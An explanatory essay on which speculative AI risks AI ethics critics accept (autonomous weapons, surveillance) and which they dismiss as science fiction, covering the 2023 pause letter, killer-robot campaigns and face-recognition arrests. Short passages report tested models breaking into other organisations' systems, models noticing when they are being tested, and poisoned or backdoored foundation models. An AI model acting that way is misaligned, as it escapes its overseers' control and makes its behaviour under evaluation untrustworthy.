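# Which speculative AI risks AI ethics critics accept and which they reject as science fiction

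## Who the critics are and what they mean by science fiction

AI ethics critics are researchers and advocates who study discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power in artificial intelligence (AI). They mostly reject warnings that AI systems could seize power from humanity or wipe it out, and many call such warnings science fiction. But they also warn of dangers that have not yet fully arrived, such as weapons that choose their own targets and states that watch whole populations automatically. Their usual opponents belong to the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work mainly on preventing catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI.

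AI ethics and AI safety are separate communities, though outsiders can easily confuse them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, attributes the difference to emphasis. Safety researchers study what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers study bias, deepfakes, privacy, energy use and other problems with existing systems. He wants to drop the older labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the dangerous systems within years.

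### Terms for kinds of harm

A present harm is one already documented in identifiable people or places. An anticipated harm has not yet occurred at the scale or in the form described, but someone argues it is coming. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they fail to prevent or stop it. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

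One technology can fall under several of these at once. Computer hacking is an example, as described in ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press explainer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. This is both misuse and a present harm. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems, which is loss of control. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend longer on safeguards. This is an anticipated harm. It would amount to takeover only if the agents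 kept lasting power over people, and to an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or never recovered.

A critic can reject the idea of an AI takeover and still accept that AI might contribute to the end of the world. Criminals could use AI to create and spread a disease that killed most people, for example, and the result could be just as final. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a professor at the University of Connecticut, has argued that current AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said in 2023, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

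### Three groups of doubters

Timnit Gebru is probably the best known of the AI ethics critics. She co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where the sociologist Alex Hanna directs research. DAIR describes its work as uncovering and mitigating the harms of current AI systems. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google before becoming chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society. Häggström records that in 2023 Whittaker called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

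The group's most famous text is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". A stochastic parrot is a language model that strings likely words together without understanding what they mean. *Stochastic Parrots* is partly a forecast. It warns that software built to mimic humans believably brings a "risk of extreme harms", and asks the field to model the consequences in advance (quoted in Willison 2023).

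Technical skeptics are computer and cognitive scientists who doubt that AI will take over or cause human extinction, mainly because of what they think AI systems can and cannot do. They include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell), Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Narayanan's view in March 2023 was fairly typical. He thought the real danger was that people were connecting error-prone language models to the internet, where their mistakes would cost someone money or injure them, rather than mass unemployment or the destruction of the human race.

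Some people in industry and politics simply want fewer rules. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who runs Landing AI, called a proposed pause in AI development "a terrible idea" in 2023 and said that governments set a terrible precedent when they halt technologies they don't understand. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Häggström treats accelerationism, the wish to build AI as fast as possible, as a third camp alongside ethics and safety.

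Ng and Gebru can sound alike on extinction, but Gebru, unlike Ng, wants companies to face much stricter laws. The groups overlap. LeCun was a technical skeptic who worked for a company that builds large models, and Narayanan complained in 2023, much as the ethics critics did, that talk of powerful AI made real harms harder to tackle.

### The letter, the sentence and the resignation

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 initial signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner.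 The letter combined familiar worries about misinformation and jobs with much larger ones: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" (extract in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

All three groups of doubters objected to the letter within about a day. Ng disliked the moratorium, and Narayanan expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Bender's objection was more personal, because the letter's first footnote cited her own paper, *Stochastic Parrots*, to support the opening line's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". She wrote that the risks she and her co-authors had in mind were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had never been about "too powerful A.I."

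In a joint reply on 31 March, the four authors (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) accused the letter's writers of fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" and of following longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future and, the four say, ignores present harm. They said the letter left out the exploitation of workers, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They added that describing software as if it had a mind shifts responsibility from the people who build it to the software itself.

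Yet they agreed with much of it, including many of its policy demands. They supported watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, which they said they had proposed in 2021. They agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make these decisions, but they didn't want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter the output of AI systems to have a say. They agreed that it was "indeed time to act", and asked for a law that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products do.

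The Future of Life Institute's staff acknowledged in turn, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that AI systems of any capacity cause harms, namely discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and weaponization. Their central premise was that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task is possible and may come soon, but they wrote, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that citing a paper implied that its authors supported one sentence, not the whole letter.

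Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might make that easier. The short text also let people sign without agreeing on how extinction would happen, so the signatures are evidence of worry but provide little information about how AI might cause it.

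Prominent people signed all the same, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. So did the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who don't sell AI. The organisers noted in their press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, and The Decoder pointed out LeCun's absence. Bender responded the same day in a post that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She wrote that when "AI bros" scream about a monster to distract from their practices, people should pull off the mask, as the cartoon detectives of *Scooby-Doo* do.

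The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

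Researchers had resigned over safety before without setting off widespread fear of AI. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that by September 2026, a summer of incidents and scientific breakthroughs had made people more receptive to such warnings, so this time fear spread.

Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That gives his denial some weight, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Richard Seymour nevertheless called extinction talk a fantasy that helps companies attract investment, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, described it as a story that the industry has imposed.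 Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but found his account "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

### Four meanings of "science fiction"

Critics use the phrase, and near relatives such as "fantasy" and "ghost story", for at least four different complaints.

Sometimes critics who call a risk science fiction mean that there is no evidence for it. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, early 2024), Hanna and Bender argued that people who fear AI doom rely on "junk science" in corporate papers that outsiders cannot reproduce and whose tests don't measure what they are supposed to. One of their examples was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Outsiders could not check this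 because OpenAI would not release the data. This is an ordinary scientific objection, which better evidence could in principle answer.

A second complaint is that a rogue machine is impossible. In the same article, Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers when shaken, and wrote that such models neither understand text nor reason. If they are right, the idea of a rogue machine is confused, and no number of strange incidents would change that. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, since Lambert counts an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, among the breakthroughs of 2026. That result does not settle whether a system capable of such mathematics also has goals of its own.

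"Science fiction" can also mean that the story comes from films. *Jacobin* illustrated Seymour's article with a still from *Terminator 2*, and Dori-Hacohen complained that other serious risks lack "Hollywood-level attention". People who fear extinction often concede the resemblance. Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded a think tank on AI risk, said in 2023 that the subject "can feel like science fiction". But the resemblance is weak evidence either way. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, decades before *The Terminator*, but Karel Čapek had already put a robot uprising on stage in the 1920s. Häggström thinks films make people underestimate the risk, because audiences used to metal robots assume that a program that only writes text is harmless, when it might act through the people it persuades. Coxon told Mills that models that notice when someone is testing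 them were once science fiction and are now "just a daily fact" of the work.

Finally, "science fiction" can mean a story that serves someone's interests. Bender's monster mask and Seymour's sales pitch are examples. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a related criticism of the pause letter in 2023, saying that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation people need now. These claims concern why a warning circulates or what effect it has. They may well be true, but they leave open whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a correct warning.

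Critics often combine these four meanings. Hanna and Bender use the first, second and last on a single page. But the differences matter when the same tests are applied to futures that critics do believe in. Critics take killer drones and total surveillance seriously, though both appear in many films, so resemblance to fiction can't be the deciding factor. Their judgments might instead depend on evidence and a causal path that people can trace, on beliefs about whether machines can be agents at all, on the political effects of talking about extinction, or on loyalty to a camp. Which of these best explains why critics accept some dangers that have not fully arrived and dismiss others?

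## Autonomous weapons: a future harm the critics accepted early

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Researchers began to campaign against such weapons in 2009, when many people still considered them science fiction. Their campaign is good evidence that AI ethics critics don't usually wait for a harm to happen before they believe in it.

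### The campaign before the weapons

American military planners had included weapons that pick their own targets in their technology roadmaps since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed the ethics of such weapons with one another. In September 2009, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow met in Sheffield, England, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), they asked governments to start discussing arms control and consider a ban, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also feared that robots would make wars easier to start.

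Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent two decades at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, also became a member. She contributed to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, in which Bächle and Bareis (2025) describe her as asking whose bodies military systems incorporate, and with what consequences for social justice. AI ethics critics ask similar questions about facial recognition and hiring software.

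The technology news site The Register (2010) mocked the committee's first big meeting, in Berlin, and wrote that "nobody serious" had paid attention to Sharkey's "robofear". People who warn of AI takeover get similar treatment today.

In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations, including ICRAC, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sharkey took the danger of these weapons seriously but rejected the idea that they would have wills of their own. Killer robots, he said in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, "are not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons. He thought that using them against an enemy who adapts, in places nobody had planned for, would be a grave military error.

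Diplomats responded fairly quickly. The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, first discussed the subject in 2014. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, counted this as a success because the committee had asked for such a discussion. Two months later the committee went further and called for a binding treaty against developing, testing, producing or using autonomous weapons in any circumstances (Sauer, 2014, *ICRAC’s new mission statement*).

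The campaigners thought autonomous weapons might be decades away. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading figure in the AI safety community, recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that Human Rights Watch and 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize said the weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". His robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". The colleagues were closer, but the campaigners were willing to spend years fighting a danger they thought might be a generation away, which is longer than many safety researchers now expect to wait for AI that rivals humanity.

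### Letters that both camps signed

The Future of Life Institute, which would publish the pause letter eight years later, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter's argument rested almost entirely on predictions. It warned that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and that an arms race would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare materials, the letter predicted that every major army would mass-produce them and that terrorists, dictators and warlords would get hold of them soon afterwards. It called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

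People who now disagree bitterly about whether AI could cause human extinction signed the same open letter on autonomous weapons. Portside's reprint, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both doubt AI takeover, among the leading signatories, alongside Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Max Tegmark and Elon Musk. Noam Chomsky and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch also signed. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that two of the centre's founders had signed too. Asaro discussed the letter a week later in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, around the seventieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

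In August 2017 the technical skeptic Gary Marcus was one of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, along with Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio. They warned of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" and of weapons that hackers could repurpose. In the letter they asked diplomats only to find some way to protect people, but the press release called for a ban, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017).

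Some critics believed the warning about autonomous weapons but distrusted the people giving it. Teresa Heffernan, a literary scholar who writes on robotics, complains in her chapter of Bächle and Bareis that many signatories of the 2015 letter had made fortunes in AI, and that they wrote as if the weapons could be separated from an industry that military money had built. She points out that Hinton helped develop the image recognition that such weapons use. She also objects to the word "autonomous", because it draws attention to the machine and away from the arms trade. But she doesn't call the weapons imaginary. Critics are much less likely to accept warnings of extinction from the same people.

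### From sensor to strike

The harm that campaigners describe has several steps, and by 2015 engineers could already build most of them.

Russell told diplomats in Geneva that year that suitable platforms for autonomous weapons already existed, including quadcopters as small as three centimetres across, and that the software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles on video. Other robots could explore and map a building.

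Next, software has to classify what the sensors pick up by checking it against criteria someone set in advance. Human Rights Watch worried about a child with a toy gun. The program may classify the child as a person holding a gun, while a soldier on the spot would probably notice that it is a child playing. An enemy can also exploit such mistakes. Carefully placed reflective tape fools at least some recognition software, according to Breaking Defense (2019).

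Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program, whose programmers can't choose its moves because it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Likewise, whoever launches the weapon doesn't know what its camera will show an hour later, so they can't have chosen the particular person it kills. None of this requires the weapon to be malicious or self-aware. In Stanford CIS's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Asaro says the issue is how the targets "are determined, and more importantly who determines them".

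An army can keep a person in the process by having an officer approve the machine's recommendations, but critics doubt that this helps as much as it seems to. An officer who has little time and can't inspect the reasons behind a recommendation will tend to approve it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. According to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, similarly feared that systems designed for efficiency would weaken human judgment and dilute responsibility.

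Campaigners use the term "accountability gap" for the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander may have meant no harm to civilians, the programmer may never have heard of the village that was hit, and the manufacturer may have delivered a weapon that passed its tests. Defenders of the weapons reply, in Russell's account, that no new gap exists, because the people who launch an attack are guilty of either criminal intent or criminal negligence. This reply covers a commander who ignored a known fault, but it is less convincing when nobody could have predicted the fault, since negligence usually means failing to foresee what a careful person would have foreseen.

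### How cheapness turns errors into mass killing

If a weapon's software mistakes one bystander in a thousand for a target, a drone that passes a thousand people will, on average, kill one of them by mistake. If an army can afford ten thousand such drones, and each passes a thousand different people, the drones will kill an average of ten thousand bystanders.

Ten thousand copies of one program also share its faults, so they will all misread the same coat or farm tool in the same way, whereas soldiers make different mistakes and some will hesitate or refuse. Russell notes that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an army worried about failure could send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 percent. Sending three makes up for misses, but if the program has identified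 the wrong man, it also makes his death nearly certain.

The speed of autonomous weapons makes it harder for people to step in. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, compares the danger to the "flash crashes" that trading programs cause on stock markets. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he asked whether rival weapons could react to each other so fast that they set off a "flash war".

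Russell thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents. He is more afraid of weapons that work as intended. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and in what he calls a speculative scenario, a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because they need no individual supervision, one person could send them all at once, with instructions to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of an ethnic group. Unlike nuclear war, a drone attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

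Kritski and Almeida also fear a catastrophe, by which they mean extreme harm from people's use of AI. They say they aren't concerned with "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". But they borrow from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that fear of the worst outcome should guide how societies handle powerful technology, and safety researchers could use the same argument to justify preparing for an AI takeover. Kritski and Almeida are willing to act on dangers that haven't arrived, so for them the difference between the two cases is whether people or machines do the harm.

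### *Slaughterbots*

Russell found that journalists kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, which led the public to think the weapons were science fiction. In response, he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which premiered at the UN talks in November 2017. In it, the chief executive of an arms company presents a tiny drone that kills people with a small explosive charge to the head. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Millions watched the film, and many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

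The Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer had announced an attack drone called the Kargu earlier that year.

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by his think tank, CNAS, Scharre also called the film "very much science fiction". He was objecting to its assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, rather than claiming that nobody could build the drone. The film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no good defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Scharre found these assumptions "questionable, at best". He told Breaking Defense that people can jam small drones, catch them in nets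 or shoot them down, and that a bigger threat would bring more money for countermeasures. Russell agreed in the same article that mass production was the barrier, since people could already build a working prototype.

They were therefore arguing about armies, terrorists and markets, and disagreed little about the weapon itself. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on national security law, sided with the film and thought such weapons were inevitable and easy to mass-produce. Nine years on, no terrorist group has carried out a massacre like the one in the film, so the ambassador's forecast looks poor and Scharre's doubts have held up better. But nine years without such an attack are weak evidence about the long-run danger, particularly if drones are still getting cheaper.

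### Libya, Gaza and Ukraine

A decision-support system recommends a person or building as a target, and a human decides whether to strike. Such a system can lead to many deaths, but it isn't an autonomous weapon, which attacks by itself. People often confuse the two.

The best-known possible use of an autonomous weapon in combat took place in Libya in 2020. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters there. The Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate, flies at 90 miles per hour and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell thinks the attack was autonomous, and he considers it a deliberate attack on men in full retreat, during an arms embargo, rather than an accident. The quoted words don't quite establish autonomy, because "remotely engaged" could also describe a piloted drone.

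The evidence from Gaza is about decision support. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) discuss three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which use personal information to help the army choose targets. They write that error-prone predictions from these systems "facilitate a significant civilian death toll". Heffernan reports that the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. This rate alone doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because an army can assign many officers to the work, but it would clearly make careful checking harder.

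The Israeli army says that Gospel has reduced civilian deaths by producing more accurate targets. Heffernan answers that the result was "maximum destruction and death in record time". The deaths are a present harm, but the software's share of the blame is unclear, because commanders also decided how many targets to attack and how many civilian deaths to accept. Even with a perfectly accurate target list, an army could still kill a great many people if it used the list to bomb homes.

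Kritski and Almeida cite AI's growing role in targeting and battlefield automation in Ukraine, but they don't identify a weapon that chose its own victims. The distinction matters there because a drone that steers itself over the last stretch towards a tank is not autonomous in the relevant sense if a pilot chose the tank.

In November 2026, activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russell wrote in 2022 that autonomous weapons "exist now", while Bächle and Bareis wrote three years later that fully autonomous weapons remained largely "a conceptual possibility". Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Russell counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation, while Bächle and Bareis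 mean weapons completely beyond human control. By Russell's definition, autonomous weapons have begun to arrive, though not the million drones in a container.

### Commercial models in military targeting

Companies that sell AI to the public have been helping with military targeting for some time. In 2018 more than 3,100 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon recognize targets in drone video. An officer on the project hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018).

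Khlaaf and colleagues extend this worry to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which is central to the AI ethics camp. Companies train these models on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and armies want the same kind of information to find people. An army using a commercial model can therefore draw up a list of targets with data that people left behind while shopping or posting photographs. The company can't reliably remove this data from the model. Outsiders can extract it by prompting the model, and some attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data have made that data easier to reconstruct.

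They also think that such models make armies less secure. An enemy could plant false material on web pages that will end up in the training data, or hide a behaviour in the model that a particular input triggers. Armies normally demand records of what went into equipment that lives depend on, but nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model. Without those records, an investigator will struggle to trace a fault and show who was negligent, which adds to the accountability gap. The three authors suggest keeping personal data out of training sets and perhaps separating military AI from commercial models altogether. Anthropic and the Pentagon later clashed over whether an AI company may refuse military uses of its models.

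Some of their evidence consists of sales pitches. Microsoft proposed using the image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, the contractor Primer advertised automatic targeting reports, and Scale AI offered US special forces an "AI ammo-factory". These pitches show what companies hoped to sell in 2024, which may differ from what soldiers used. The paper acknowledges that its deadliest examples, the three Israeli systems, are not foundation models, and calls them a precedent.

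That inference is reasonable, but it is about the future. In the same paper, Khlaaf and colleagues complain that policymakers' fixation on "hypothetical" chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made with AI help has drawn attention away from military uses that already endanger civilians. They plainly accept some forecasting, but they want a forecast to start from something that has already killed people.

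### The case for the weapons

American and British diplomats have argued at the UN that automation can protect civilians by identifying targets faster and more accurately. The Economist's *Once were warriors*, a review of Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, compares the technology with human soldiers, who are prone to "fear, rage and exhaustion". The argument is serious because if a machine is better than a frightened soldier at telling a fighter from a farmer, more civilians will die under a ban. The review applies this argument to weapons with narrow autonomy, working alongside systems that people control, and reports that Scharre sees profound dangers in fully autonomous ones.

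Russell accepts that recognition software has improved since 2015, when he thinks it probably couldn't have met this standard. He replies that the argument depends on armies using autonomous weapons as sparingly as they now use piloted drones. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed in each strike, but is so cheap and easy to use that an army carries out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians die. The jump in the number of targets in Gaza is some evidence for this concern, even though people still approved the attacks.

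Autonomous weapons could also spare soldiers' lives by putting robots in their place. The signatories of the 2015 letter conceded this but argued that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own people. Russell adds that if robots could settle a war by fighting each other, countries could settle it with a game of tiddlywinks instead. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. If he is right, taking soldiers off the battlefield may only shift more of the deaths to civilians.

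Some opponents object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds and would do so even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. ICRAC's founders took this view in 2009, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines with the power to kill "morally repugnant". Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called delegating such decisions "fundamentally wrong" in 2016. This moral objection helps explain how critics could commit to a ban before there was much evidence about how the weapons would perform.

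### The talks in Geneva

Guterres wanted governments to begin negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. The countries in the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November to consider what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future legal instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules, and a clear majority supported the idea of a binding protocol by 2028.

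But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back over the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but his account is detailed. Supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" one that would include prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to those words as well. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

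Countries have agreed to keep talking until 2028 but have not committed to binding rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might see the glass as half empty. Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that countries had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who has long criticized military AI, were just as disappointed. On this subject, Tegmark and the critics of military AI still want nearly the same thing.

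Supporters of a treaty could now go to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Russell predicted in 2022 that they would end up there, and Asaro already presented ICRAC's ethical case to an informal Assembly meeting in May 2025 (ICRAC 2025). Another possibility is a narrower ban on small weapons that target people, which Russell and others discussed at Tegmark's house in 2019. It would ban the swarms but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing but would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

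## Mass surveillance and authoritarian control: why critics call it a present harm

Critics of AI surveillance have had less need for forecasts than campaigners against autonomous weapons, because police and governments already use AI to identify and track people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lists the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". The writers, three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google, are technical skeptics who consider extinction by a superintelligent machine possible but extremely unlikely. They worried that the subject would distract regulators from mass surveillance.

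Critics are only partly right to call mass surveillance and authoritarian control present harms. Some surveillance harms have identifiable victims and have led to lawsuits. Others, such as a police state that nobody can ever overthrow, are about as hypothetical as anything the AI safety community fears.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries included many darker- and lighter-skinned people of both sexes. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women.

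These figures are out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the same three companies' programs misjudged between 1.5 and 17 percent of darker-skinned women. Amazon's program, which the first study had left out, misjudged 31 percent.

Police use face recognition for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In comparisons of two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But some programs that search whole databases showed no such gap, and the fairest of these were also among the most accurate. The danger to an innocent person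 therefore depends a good deal on which product the local police have bought. NIST still publishes error rates by age, sex and race in *FRTE Demographics*, which it updated in March 2025.

A false match can lead to an arrest even if a person checks it. A detective uploads a still from a security camera, and the software lists the most similar faces in its database, even if the culprit isn't in it. The detective may then show a witness a set of photographs that includes the top candidate. The witness picks him out because he looks like the culprit, which is also why the software listed him, so the identification adds little new evidence.

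Officers sometimes ignore evidence that a face recognition match is wrong. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Kimberlee Williams lost her job after Maryland police relied on a false match. Five years later, she was still afraid it would happen again, the ACLU of Georgia reports.

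In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States caused by face recognition, nearly all of them of Black people. In 2026 Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted Robert Dillon, who is white, as the fifteenth case. The Federation of American Scientists put the total at nine in March of that year, so groups apparently differ about which cases to include. Fifteen is a tiny number compared with the millions of arrests US police make each year, but it is probably too low, because defendants can't attribute an arrest to face recognition if police never disclosed using it.

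In New Orleans, police reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network, Project NOLA, despite a city ordinance that limited face recognition to investigations of specific past crimes. The alerts, which officers did not consistently disclose, led to dozens of arrests, according to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*.

Another problem with live scanning is that almost everyone who walks past a camera is innocent. Suppose the cameras check 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the software catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. About 100 of the roughly 110 alerts will be wrong.

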